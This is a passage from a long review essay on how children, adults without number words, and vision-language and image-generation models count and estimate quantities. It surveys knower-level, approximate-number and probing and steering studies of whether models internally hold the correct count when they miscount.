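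For the first few words, the evidence favours Carey. If a child could match words to levels in the container, it would be odd for a two-knower who can recite to ten to need months to learn "three". When Le Corre and Carey (2007) asked children to say how many items they saw without counting, some CP-knowers did not give larger number words for larger sets beyond about four items. They could count out eight toys but had not yet linked "eight" to their rough sense of how many eight is, so that link cannot be what taught them to count. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, still defend the view that number concepts begin with small sets rather than approximate magnitudes.

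The bootstrapping step is more controversial. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both infer Carey's rule, which one can write as

word for (n + 1) = the word that comes after (word for n)

Fran goes on to learn "ten", "eleven" and so on. Jan's parents teach her that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again. She says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one. Jan follows the rule as strictly as Fran does, but she has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. The rule leads to the natural numbers only if the list of words already has the right structure, and bootstrapping doesn't explain how a child learns that structure.

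In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, Carey (2008) responds to a later article by Rips and colleagues by saying that this was meant only as a first step. In her account, the list starts as a placeholder, symbols whose only meaning is their order, and children use logic, recursion and several further rounds of bootstrapping to turn it into a full concept of number. She adds that Rips and colleagues, who think children acquire something like the axioms of arithmetic directly, have not said what form that knowledge takes or how children acquire it.

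Carey accepts in her reply that the first step covers only a finite stretch of numbers. This leaves a gap in explaining how people grasp that numbers go on forever, but it matters less for explaining why children fail to hand over three toys. The Give-a-Number task could not distinguish Fran from Jan with fewer than ten toys on the table.

Other researchers think both sides overstate the role of counting. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, Spelke (2017) argues that children discover the natural numbers by learning the grammar of phrases that combine number words with nouns. In *Origins of numbers*, Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione (2025) propose that people build number concepts from the same mental operations, such as repetition, that they use for geometric patterns.

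### People without exact number words

If number words supply the exactness, adults who lack them should be able to judge large quantities only roughly. Two studies published in 2004 tested this in the Brazilian Amazon. Pica, Lemer, Izard and Dehaene found that the Mundurukú, who have no words for numbers above five, could compare and add large sets approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with more than four or five items. Peter Gordon studied the Pirahã, whose language seemed to have words only for roughly one, roughly two and many. He asked people to match the number of objects he laid out. For sets of four or more, their answers had a coefficient of variation of 0.15, which is typical of estimates. They made errors even when they only had to match a row of objects directly in front of them.

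In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first checked what the Pirahã words mean. When they added spools of thread one at a time, every speaker used *hói* for one spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", and the language appears to have no word even for exactly one.

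The researchers then laid out spools and asked people to put down the same number of balloons in a line. Fourteen adults took part, and nine of them also did the last task in the table.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct trials | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 | – |
| In a line with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 | – |
| In a line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 | 0.16 |
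| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 | 0.15 |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 | 0.21 |

People were almost always exactly right when they could put each balloon next to a spool, but they estimated when they had to remember the spools or match them with a line running in another direction. Gordon's participants had failed the task with the even line, and Frank and colleagues suspect this was because the batteries he used had rolled about on an uneven surface.

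The matching results show that these adults knew that one balloon too many or too few would be wrong. But they could have matched the spools without an exact idea of, say, seven, because putting one balloon beside each spool gives the right number. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities from one place or time to another.

*Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three studies of the Pirahã, disputes this and holds that people need number words to recognise quantities above three exactly. In 2012, Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that Pirahã speakers again made errors in direct matching. They suggested that people in the village Frank and colleagues visited had done better because Madora had earlier introduced invented number words there. It therefore remains uncertain whether people can match large sets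 exactly without ever having encountered number words.

The finding about memory is better supported, because it holds in all these studies and also for people who have number words. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that English speakers perform much like the Pirahã when they are prevented from counting. Knowing the word "seven" helps little when a person can't count at that moment.

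### Why the wrong number can have different causes

When someone asks for eight toys and gets six, the fault may lie in the sense of quantity, the meaning of the word, the link between the two, or the counting procedure. A six-month-old does not distinguish eight dots from twelve. A two-knower can see that three toys are more than two but doesn't know which set "three" refers to. Some CP-knowers know exactly what "eight" means and can count out eight toys, but can't tell at a glance that a set has about eight. A child with none of these problems may still skip a toy while counting.

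Several of these explanations often fit the number of toys a child hands over, so psychologists compare tasks. If a child who gave the wrong number also can't point to the card with three sheep, the child probably doesn't know the word "three". If the child points to the right card, the child more likely had trouble assembling the set.

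## How well do models count, and do their errors look human?

Testolin and colleagues used the naming and production tasks to find out whether AI models count, estimate or do neither. They tested seven VLMs and five image generators with one to ten objects. Newer models are more accurate than most of those tested, but the study shows how to tell different kinds of error apart.

### What a pattern of errors can show

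For each model and each kind of object, the researchers drew up a grid of how often the model gave each answer to each true number. Such a grid could show several patterns:

| Pattern of answers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Right for every number | Counting, or something equally exact |
| Right up to about four, with errors beyond | Subitizing, or a half-learned counting procedure |
| Centred on the true number, with a spread that grows in proportion to it | Estimation, as with the ANS |
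| A few favourite numbers, whatever the picture shows | A prior from training, with little use of the picture |
| Different errors for apples and for people | No general sense of number that covers all objects |

The researchers also gave each model a knower level, using much the same criteria psychologists use for children, including the rule that the model must get a number right at least 67% of the time.

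A child's level shows which number words the child understands, but a model's level may show only how precisely it estimates. Suppose a model cannot count at all and estimates with a coefficient of variation of 0.08, about half the typical adult value. Rounded to whole numbers, its estimates would be right 79% of the time for five objects, 70% for six and 63% for seven, so the 67% rule would classify it as a six-knower.

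An earlier version of the study, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, found that GPT-4V and Gemini were six-knowers, reliable up to six and no further. Children are never six-knowers, because they go straight from being four-knowers to being cardinal-principle (CP) knowers. A model that is reliable only up to six has therefore not reached a late stage of learning to count, and is more likely to be a precise estimator or to have learned the small numbers one at a time.

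The 2025 version of the study classifies both models as four-knowers, although GPT-4V's accuracy is 74% in both versions. DALL-E 3 dropped from four-knower to one-knower as its accuracy fell from 48% to 32%. The researchers suspect OpenAI had cut the computing power available to users, but they had also switched from counting objects by hand to using a detector. The levels are evidently too unstable to rely on heavily.

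The 2024 version also tested for scalar variability by plotting the spread of answers against the average answer on logarithmic axes, where scalar variability would give a slope of 1. DALL-E 3 came closest, with slopes between 0.85 and 1.10 for all four kinds of object. GPT-4V had slopes of 0.98 for people and 1.07 for butterflies, but 0.73 for dots. For BLIP-2, and for Gemini with most objects, the points did not fall on a line.

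This test is weak when the numbers only go up to ten. Each line is fitted to ten points at most, and to fewer when the researchers had to leave out numbers on which a model made no errors. GPT-4V's slope of 1.23 for rows of clip art still counted as consistent with 1.

### What the models got right and wrong

The table gives the 2025 results. The average error is the average difference between the answer and the true number, as a share of the true number. Random answers between 1 and 20 would score 2.38. The last column gives the lowest correlation between any two of a model's grids for different kinds of object. A low value means the model's errors depended heavily on the kind of object.

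| Model | Correct | Average error | Knower level | Lowest correlation between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | 89% | 0.01 | 4 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4V | 74% | 0.13 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Gemini Pro | 60% | 0.10 | 4 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA | 37% | 0.13 | 2 | 0.52 |
| BLIP-2 | 29% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.27 |
| ViLT | 28% | 0.27 | 1 | 0.04 |
| **Production** | | | | |
| FLUX | 44% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 |
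| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 41% | 0.26 | 3 | 0.37 |
| DALL-E 2 | 34% | 0.37 | 2 | 0.63 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32% | 0.47 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 28% | 0.39 | 1 | 0.43 |

A smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, named 82% of the numbers correctly. It did better than GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, which are probably far larger, so size alone does not explain the ranking.

ViLT and BLIP-2 often answered "four" or "six" whatever the picture showed, and sometimes got even one or two objects wrong. Researchers suggested in 2024 that these answers correspond to common layouts in the training pictures. The models' errors also varied with the kind of object. People who cannot count still estimate apples much as they estimate butterflies, so these models lacked something more basic than a counting procedure.

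The better VLMs made more consistent errors, though not always small ones. GPT-4V was wrong on 26% of the pictures with an average error of 0.13 over all of them, so its wrong answers missed by about half the true number on average. Gemini was wrong more often, but its wrong answers missed by only about a quarter. Some of its mistakes came from how it read the question. When the researchers asked how many "things" were in a picture of one apple, Gemini sometimes said two, an apple and a white background. (The researchers left these answers out.)

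The generators were worse at producing a requested number of objects than the best VLMs were at naming the number shown. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew no correct pictures when the prompt asked for nine or ten objects. When asked for eight dots, FLUX and DALL-E 2 sometimes arranged the wrong number of dots in the shape of an 8, which shows that the number in the prompt affected these pictures as a shape instead of a quantity.

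### Comparing models with people

To measure how humanlike the answers were, Testolin and colleagues simulated an ideal human observer that makes no errors up to four and estimates larger numbers with a coefficient of variation of 0.15. The grids of the four best VLMs correlated with the observer's grid at 0.89 to 0.93.

A high score shows that a model's answers follow the true number, but it is weak evidence that the model estimates as people do. If the observer's estimates follow a normal distribution, a model that counted perfectly would still score about 0.8, because both would give the right number more often than any other. DALL-E 3 scored 0.84 while drawing the right number only 32% of the time.

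Few studies give people and models the same pictures, but *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) does, asking both to estimate what proportion of the squares in a picture are black. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, which answer directly, gave clearly higher estimates than people. The estimates of o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, which reason before answering, were slightly too low but closer to the human ones. Even when the averages are similar, a model that reasons in words may be using a quite different method from a person who glances at a picture.

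### Programs built only for counting

Engineers have also built programs just for counting. Some detect candidate objects and add them up, while others estimate the total directly from the image. Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, compared three such programs with four VLMs on scenes of up to 40 objects. One image set, FSC-147, consists of photographs. The researchers generated another, SolidCount, which shows 8 to 40 simple solids such as cubes, with almost no overlap.

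| | Photographs: correct | Photographs: average miss | SolidCount: correct | SolidCount: average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 2.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21% | 3.4 | 61% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23% | 3.7 | 30% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 3.5 | 21% | 2.1 |
| T2ICount (counting program) | 38% | 3.7 | 3% | 68 |
| TFOC (counting program) | 14% | 7.8 | 3% | 192 |
| PseCo (counting program) | 1% | 32 | 6% | 254 |

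The counting programs did worst on the images that look easiest. Half of the SolidCount scenes have a checkerboard background, and the programs counted its squares as objects. PseCo's counts were off by an average of 101 against plain grey fabric and 406 against the checkerboard. Its settings were part of the problem. Adjusting one threshold for these scenes cut the average error to about 6, but PseCo still got only 9% exactly right. The background had little effect on the VLMs' counts, probably because the request for "geometric shapes" led them to ignore it.

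No system scored above 4% accuracy on another set of photographs. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the images. Many objects were half outside the frame or hidden behind others, and in a pile of logs it was unclear what counted as one log.

The wording of the request also made a difference. In one version, the researchers asked the VLMs to draw a box around each object and label it before stating the total, which resembles the way people count. On SolidCount, this helped Claude a great deal and Gemini somewhat, but not GPT-5. On the photographs, only Gemini improved, and only slightly.

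In these results, the VLMs tended to count more accurately when the objects varied, which does not look human. Gemini was right on 70% of scenes with many different shapes, but on only 53% of scenes where all the shapes were the same. Most of the VLMs also did better when the colours varied, whereas people tend to underestimate the number of objects in a set with mixed colours. Hou and colleagues suggest that VLMs confuse identical objects with one another, and so miss some or count them twice.

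### When a good estimate is enough

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, built a larger test with tighter control over the images' appearance. Its 10,800 computer-generated images each show 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. Seven openly available models had to choose among these twelve numbers. Their accuracy ranged from 15.6% for InternVL3-1B to 84.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 8% for guessing.

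A model can do well on this test without counting. An adult who estimates 46 objects with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 will say exactly "46" only about 6% of the time. But the neighbouring options are 29 and 74, so if the same adult picks the option nearest to their estimate, they will choose 46 about 87% of the time. An accuracy of 84% could therefore come from estimation alone.

The spacing of the options also makes it possible to test Weber's law. From 5 upwards, each option is very roughly one and a half times the one before, so someone who follows the law should stay almost equally accurate as the sets grow. The table compares the four strongest models with the adult in the example.

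| Objects | Four strongest models | Estimator with a coefficient of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 18 | 86% | 80% |
| 29 to 100 | 52% | 83% |

The models were slightly better than this adult on the smaller sets and much worse on the larger ones, partly because all of them underestimated sets above 50. People also underestimate large sets, but the models' accuracy drops more steeply than it would from scalar variability alone.

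The three weakest models, like ViLT and BLIP-2, kept repeating a few answers regardless of the picture.

The researchers made six versions of the images to find out whether models judge number or something else:

- **Baseline:** all the objects are the same size, so the total area grows with the number.
- **Fixed total area:** the objects get smaller as their number rises.
- **Fixed outline:** the objects stay within a boundary of about the same length, so larger sets are more crowded.
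- **Silhouettes:** the objects from the baseline lose their texture.
- **Coloured dots:** the objects lose their shape as well.
- **Grey dots:** the dots also lose their colour.

The four strongest models' average accuracy ranged from 72% with silhouettes to 81% with grey dots. Fixing the total area did not lower their accuracy (79%, against 78% at baseline), so they were not just judging how much of the picture the objects covered. But in those images larger sets have smaller objects, so the size of a single object indicates the number. The weaker models may have used this cue, since their accuracy rose from 20% to 32%.

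Fu and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activity, layer by layer, to find where information about number appears. In both weak and strong models, a simple probe could recover the number from early layers of the vision encoder. In the last layers of the language model, however, the information stayed intact in the strong models but degraded in the weak ones. This suggests that the weak models' errors come less from encoding the number than from turning it into an answer.

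However, the probes learned from the coloured dots, which are all the same size, so more dots also cover more of the picture. A probe that used only the covered area would have done just as well. The probes also only had to separate the same twelve widely spaced numbers, so their success doesn't show that the encoder holds an exact count. Fu and colleagues point out that the evidence is correlational.

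### Where the strongest models stand

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed on simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 48 of them about counting objects. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try.

Counting remains one of the models' weak points. Miscounted objects made up 23% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, although counting was among the easiest tasks for people. Extra reasoning hardly helped. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. With more reasoning, this rate rose by only 1.9 percentage points for counting, the smallest gain of any category, compared with 28.5 points for questions about following strict constraints.

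More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. A careful counter who skips an object makes this kind of error, but so does a good estimator when the set is small. A model can also miscount because it misperceives the picture. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. A model that overlooks a wisp of steam will get this wrong however well it counts. People can't subitize this set, because they first have to pick out the right mugs.

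Results look far worse in another test from November 2026, *HumanSightBench* by Su, Lin and colleagues (2026). The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. One question was to count the rings with exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16. The models described going through the picture region by region with coordinates, as if they were counting, but their totals differed widely between tries.

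The two results are compatible because of how the researchers chose their questions. Su and colleagues kept questions that three people had all answered correctly and removed those that were easy for models. The people could also zoom in, while some of the models received a resized picture. Kelly and colleagues also chose hard questions, but they used older models to identify them, and most of the models they tested came out later. Neither test measures how often a current model miscounts objects in an ordinary photograph.

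### Do models subitize, and do they have an ANS?

When researchers say that a model subitizes, they are so far describing only its accuracy, which is high up to about four objects and lower beyond that. For people, psychologists also have evidence from response times and afterimages. A VLM that answers with a single number runs through the same layers for two chairs as for twelve, so its response time could not show the change that people's response times show at about four.

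Models do not share a limit near four. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the largest number of dots a model can name reliably varies from 3 to 150, depending on the model. Small numbers are far more common than large ones in the captions of training pictures, which might be enough to explain why models do better on them.

The case for something like an ANS is stronger. The better models' answers centre on the true number, and information that varies with number appears early in the vision encoder. But varied shapes and colours help models and not people, and the models' accuracy on large sets falls faster than Weber's law predicts. The spread in their answers may also have a different source. A person may give two different estimates for the same picture, while a VLM whose software always picks the most likely token will repeat its answer, so any spread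 must come from differences between pictures.

Fu and colleagues gave language models the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100. In the four strongest models, the internal vectors lay roughly along a logarithmic scale, much like the one some psychologists propose for the approximate number system.

Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tested whether such a scale comes with scalar variability. He put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five different sentences and measured how much its vector varied between sentences in three language models. Under scalar variability, this variation would grow in proportion to the number, with an exponent of 1. Along the direction that represents size, the variation instead shrank as the numbers grew, with average exponents between −0.09 and −0.21. The variation was closely related to how often a number appears in text,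 probably because common numbers occur in more varied contexts.

Variation between five sentences is only a proxy for noise, and reading "46" is different from seeing 46 dots. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a human-like number scale from text without human-like noise, so the scale alone is not evidence of an approximate number system (ANS).

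## When a vision-language model miscounts, is the right count still inside it?

Suppose a vision-language model answers "ten" for a photograph of twelve chairs. The number twelve may never have formed anywhere in the model, in which case the model needs a better way of adding up what is in the picture. Or the model may have formed the number and lost it in the readout, and a small change near the output might be enough to correct the answer.

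Several research groups attribute miscounts to the step that turns the model's internal representation into an answer, partly because number is already detectable in the early layers of the vision encoder, according to *NumerosityVLM* (2026). In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) asked seven VLMs to count up to nine simple shapes and trained probes on the layers of some of the best models. They concluded that the last layer contains the right count, but the output layer, which converts the last vector into token probabilities, maps it to the wrong number. Retraining only the output layer improved accuracy by up to 21%.

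Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, object that the pictures were too simple to support this conclusion. They point out that with such pictures, a probe can be over 99% accurate before the language model has processed anything. A successful probe may therefore reveal more about the pictures than about the model. For each experiment, it matters what the probe detected and whether the model used that information.

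### A model that counts to 99 in text and 49 in pictures

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small VLM from scratch so that they could control everything it learned. They first trained its language model to count how often a letter appears in a string of 361 characters, up to 99 times. Then they trained the whole model to count the black stones in pictures of a Go board, a 19-by-19 grid, but never showed it more than 49 black stones. They continued the text training during this stage so that the model would not lose its ability to count letters. The boards also contained white stones, to stop the model from judging the count by how full the board was.

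The trained model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones up to 49. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to 0%, although it could still write "75" when a string contained the letter 75 times.

To check whether the vision encoder had lost track of the stones, the researchers trained a probe that looks at one patch of the picture at a time. Each stone fills exactly one patch, so the encoder produces 361 vectors, z₁ to z₃₆₁, one for each position on the board. The probe f returns 1 if the patch contains a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. Pang and colleagues call the sum the hidden number:

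hidden number = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

The researchers count any difference between the hidden number and the true number as a visual error, and any difference between the hidden number and the model's answer as a language error. If a board has 75 stones and the hidden number is 75, but the model answers "49", then the visual error is 0 and the language error is 26. The researchers trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the hidden number stayed correct up to 120. They conclude that the model detects the stones but makes its mistake when it turns the quantity into a number word.

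The wrong answers give some support to this. For 75 stones, the model's answers clustered on 49, the largest number in its picture training, and on 5 and 6, whereas estimates would have spread around 75. Sometimes the model gave no answer. Pang and colleagues interpret all of these as defaults that the model memorised in training.

The model could instead have answered 5 or 6 because it stopped writing too early. It writes numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on pictures, every answer that began with 5 or 6 ended after that digit. So it might correctly begin to write "57" but stop after the 5. If so, most of the 5s should come from boards with 50 to 59 stones.

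### Who does the adding?

The hidden number is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because the probe only classifies each patch as a yes or a no, and the experimenters add up the 361 results to get the total. A sheet of paper with 75 ticks contains the number 75 in the same sense, even if nobody has counted them. The probe's success with 120 stones is also unsurprising, since a patch with a black stone looks much the same however many other stones there are. Pang and colleagues also probed each layer of the language model and recovered the number perfectly, but they describe this as an extension of the same method, so the same objection applies.

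The probe's result resembles the case of a person with three open object files, who has a record of each chair but none of the number three. To show that the model represents a total, the researchers need a task that depends on the whole board.

The researchers trained the model to say whether a picture and a string contained the same number of items, again with no more than 49 stones in training. When they tested it with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Beyond 99, its accuracy fell to chance. No single patch shows whether 75 stones match 75 letters, so the model must have combined information from different parts of the board. It seems to form something like a total even for quantities it cannot name.

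That total may only be approximate. A person who can't count can still tell that 75 stones are more than 50 letters, so a rough estimate is enough to compare quantities that are far apart. Also, a model with an exact total for both should have scored close to 100%.

The matching result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own explanation, the fractured magnitude hypothesis, that the model has separate, unconnected number systems for pictures and text. If that were so, the model could not have matched stones to letters at all.

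Pang and colleagues support the hypothesis with a study of attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. They looked for the smallest set of heads the model needed for each task, and in 74% of cases the sets for pictures and text shared no heads. But the language part of this small model has only four heads, so if each task depended on one random head, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

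The researchers also tested whether the model uses the patches that the probe identifies. They blocked the model from attending to the patches for a few black stones. When they hid up to three stones, the answer almost always fell by exactly that number. When they hid five, it fell by exactly five about three-quarters of the time. This is good evidence that the model builds its answer from individual stones instead of judging how dark the board is.

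However, hiding a patch is much like taking a stone off the board, so any system that counts correctly would give a lower answer. The researchers also ran this test only on boards with up to 49 stones, which the model already counted perfectly. The test therefore shows how the model counts when it succeeds, but not whether it forms an exact total internally for a board with 75 stones.

### The same test on a larger model

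Pang and colleagues then repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large model that Alibaba trained on ordinary data. They used 6-by-6 boards with up to 20 black stones and enlarged each stone to fill exactly one visual token. The model remained fairly good at counting letters. Its accuracy with stones dropped sharply beyond five and was close to zero by fifteen, but the hidden number was off by less than 0.1 on average.

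The objection about who does the adding applies here too. Qwen's errors also look different from the small model's. They were spread widely instead of clustering on a few numbers, which suggests estimation. The cause is probably different too. The small model's training data had no pictures of more than 49 stones labelled with their number, whereas Qwen's very likely included many labelled pictures of six or more objects.

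The drop after five also seems to be specific to these boards. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right about 91% of the time when counting one to nine identical shapes on a white background. The white stones may make the boards hard, since the model has to leave them out of the count.

### Probes for the true count and the stated count

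El-Shangiti and colleagues probed a single vector, the one at the end of the prompt from which the model starts to generate its answer, so they did not have to add up patches. They studied two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models, mostly with computer-generated images of one to nine shapes.

They trained separate probes on this vector to predict the true count, the model's stated count and whether the model was wrong. If the model outputs "five" for an image of seven shapes, the correct probe outputs are "seven", "five" and "wrong".

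Most types of probe recovered the true count well, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) above 0.8. Probes for the true count already worked in fairly early layers, while probes for the stated count worked best in layers near the end. One would expect this order if a model computes the quantity first and its answer later.

But a high score means less for a model that is right 91% of the time, because a probe for either the true count or the stated count will mostly predict the other too. InternVL2-1B is a better test because it was right on only about a quarter of the images. Its stated count was hard to predict, with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, but the error probes scored above 0.9.

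#### Do the two probes use different information?

The researchers next compared which directions in the model's activity the probes rely on. They extracted the k main directions from the weights of each probe and calculated

similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

where each ρ measures how closely a direction from one probe lines up with one from the other, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). For the nonlinear probes, the similarity between the true count and the stated count was close to 0. For the linear probes it was higher, though still limited. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the correct count, but along directions that have little influence on its answer.

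The lowest scores may have a simpler explanation. Even two nonlinear probes for the same count might look dissimilar if they were trained from different random weights, because a nonlinear probe can reach the same prediction in many ways, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Qwen3-VL-8B could help settle this. On images where its stated count nearly always matches the true count, the two probes are trained on nearly the same labels. If they still rely on perpendicular directions, the difference comes from the probes, not the model. The linear probes are less vulnerable to this problem, and they show a weaker separation.

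#### Steering with the answer key

To test whether these directions affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B. They used a linear probe that has a separate weight vector w for each possible count. If h is the model's activity, the steering formula is

v = (w_true − w_stated) / ‖w_true − w_stated‖

new h = h + α · s · v

where s is the typical size of the numbers in h, and α sets the strength of the push. If an image has seven shapes and the model says "five", the formula pushes the activity towards the probe's direction for "seven" and away from its direction for "five".

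On images with mixed shapes and colours, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. On two other sets of images, it rose by six to eight percentage points. Pushing in random directions did not help, and strong random pushes made the model worse, so the effect on the answer is specific to the probe's directions.

But the experimenters needed the correct answer to calculate v. When an image had seven shapes, they pushed the model towards "seven". If they had pushed it towards "three", it would probably have said "three" more often, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had counted three. The experiment shows what changes the output, but it can't show that the model already had the answer. A fairer test would take the target from the probe's reading of the model's activity instead of the known count.

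Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, show how misleading successful probing and steering can be. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object in a photograph was above or below another. The model was right 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a probe could read the correct answer from its activity 94% of the time. Steering then raised the model's accuracy to 79%, which made it look as if steering had helped the model use knowledge it already had.

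Then they replaced the photographs with a blank grey image. The model's accuracy stayed at 60%, and steering still raised it by 19 points, compared with 21 with the real photographs. The model had not been using the photographs for this question. It had a strong tendency to answer "above", and the researchers conclude that both the probe and the steering had picked up that tendency.

The same control would be useful for counting. If a push towards "seven" makes a model report seven shapes in a grey rectangle, the push supplies the answer.

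Probes for counts are less exposed to this problem when every image comes with the same question, because information about the number can then come only from the image. But El-Shangiti and colleagues drew all their shapes at a fixed size, so their probes may still rely on the total area the shapes cover, which grows with the count.

#### Asking again

El-Shangiti and colleagues also used the error probes to prompt corrections. When a probe flagged an answer, their software showed the model that answer, told it the answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on images with mixed shapes and colours.

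| Model | First answer | Asking again about flagged answers | Asking again about every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 31.8% | 23.5% |

InternVL2-4B gained 15.6 points, the most in the study's main comparison, but asking again about every image worked just as well, so the error probe only saved computing time for this model. The probe was more useful for InternVL2-1B, which did worse when the researchers challenged all its answers, including the correct ones.

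This could mean that a model's activity contains a signal that its answer is wrong. But models make more mistakes when there are more shapes, so a probe can predict errors fairly well just by detecting crowded images. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that their error probes in the vision encoder did this, and probes in later layers could use the same shortcut. Better second answers don't prove that the model already had the right count either, because there were only nine possible answers and one had just been ruled out for it.

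### Repeated actions in video

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) provide stronger evidence that a model can contain a more accurate count than the one it outputs. They tested video models on clips of people exercising, each with one to twenty complete repetitions. For the two best general-purpose models, they compared the answer with the count a probe read from the vector that the output layer uses to produce the answer's first token.

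The probe was linear, like the output layer, so it could not do elaborate counting of its own. It also read a single vector, so the experimenters had nothing to add up. They trained it on 1,000 clips and tested it on clips from other videos. The table shows how far, on average, the model's answer and the probe's estimate were from the true number.

| Model and clips | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
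| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, all clips | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, 14 to 20 repetitions | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all clips | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 14 to 20 repetitions | 13.4 | 3.5 |

The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they learned in training that every clip has between one and twenty repetitions. The test clips were evenly divided among these numbers, so always answering "ten" would be off by 5 on average, and Qwen's own answers were further off than that. But both probes did clearly better than always answering "ten".

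Khoshnoodi and Bargal ruled out several shortcuts. A probe for Cosmos-Reason2 trained on shuffled labels did no better than random guessing. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but when the researchers corrected for duration, the probe's readings still correlated at 0.71 with the true number, against 0.33 for the model's answers. Missing frames also don't fully explain the models' errors on high counts, since even with eight frames per repetition, Qwen's average error rose from 2.9 for five repetitions to 7.9 for twenty.

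However, the probes came within one of the true number on only about half of the clips for Cosmos-Reason2 and 45% for Qwen. The vector contained a better estimate than the model's answer, but usually not a precise count.

The models' answers were concentrated on a few numbers, with ten alone making up 13.7% of all answers. The researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the words "one" to "twenty", to avoid bias from numbers that take more than one token to write. Qwen gave the highest probability to "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 to "eighteen", whatever the clip showed. How often the models gave a number also correlated moderately (0.41) with how common its word is in text. This looks like a prior that overrides the information from the video. The most frequent numbers changed with the format of the answer, so the prior seems to be tied to particular tokens more than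 to quantities.

The researchers also made 10,000 artificial clips in which, for example, a disc flashes up to twenty times in four seconds. The probes came within one of the true number on more than 90% of these clips, while the models did so on fewer than 18%. The exercise clips are better evidence that the models represent the number of repetitions, because the models received only about sixteen frames of each artificial clip. With twenty flashes, some must fall between frames, so nobody could count them directly from those frames. Each number of flashes still leaves its own pattern in the frames, and a probe could learn which pattern goes with which label.

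Khoshnoodi and Bargal's probe shows that a better answer was available at the last step, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer it gave.

### How a count reaches the answer

Che and colleagues traced that process in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a method called activation patching. They made pairs of images that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They recorded the model's activity on the five-dot image. Then they ran the model on the three-dot image, replaced part of its activity with the matching part of the recording, and checked whether the answer changed to "five".

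In this method, the replacement comes from the model's own processing of another picture, so the experimenters don't have to build the answer into it. If the model's answer changes to "five", the part they replaced carried information about number that the model used.

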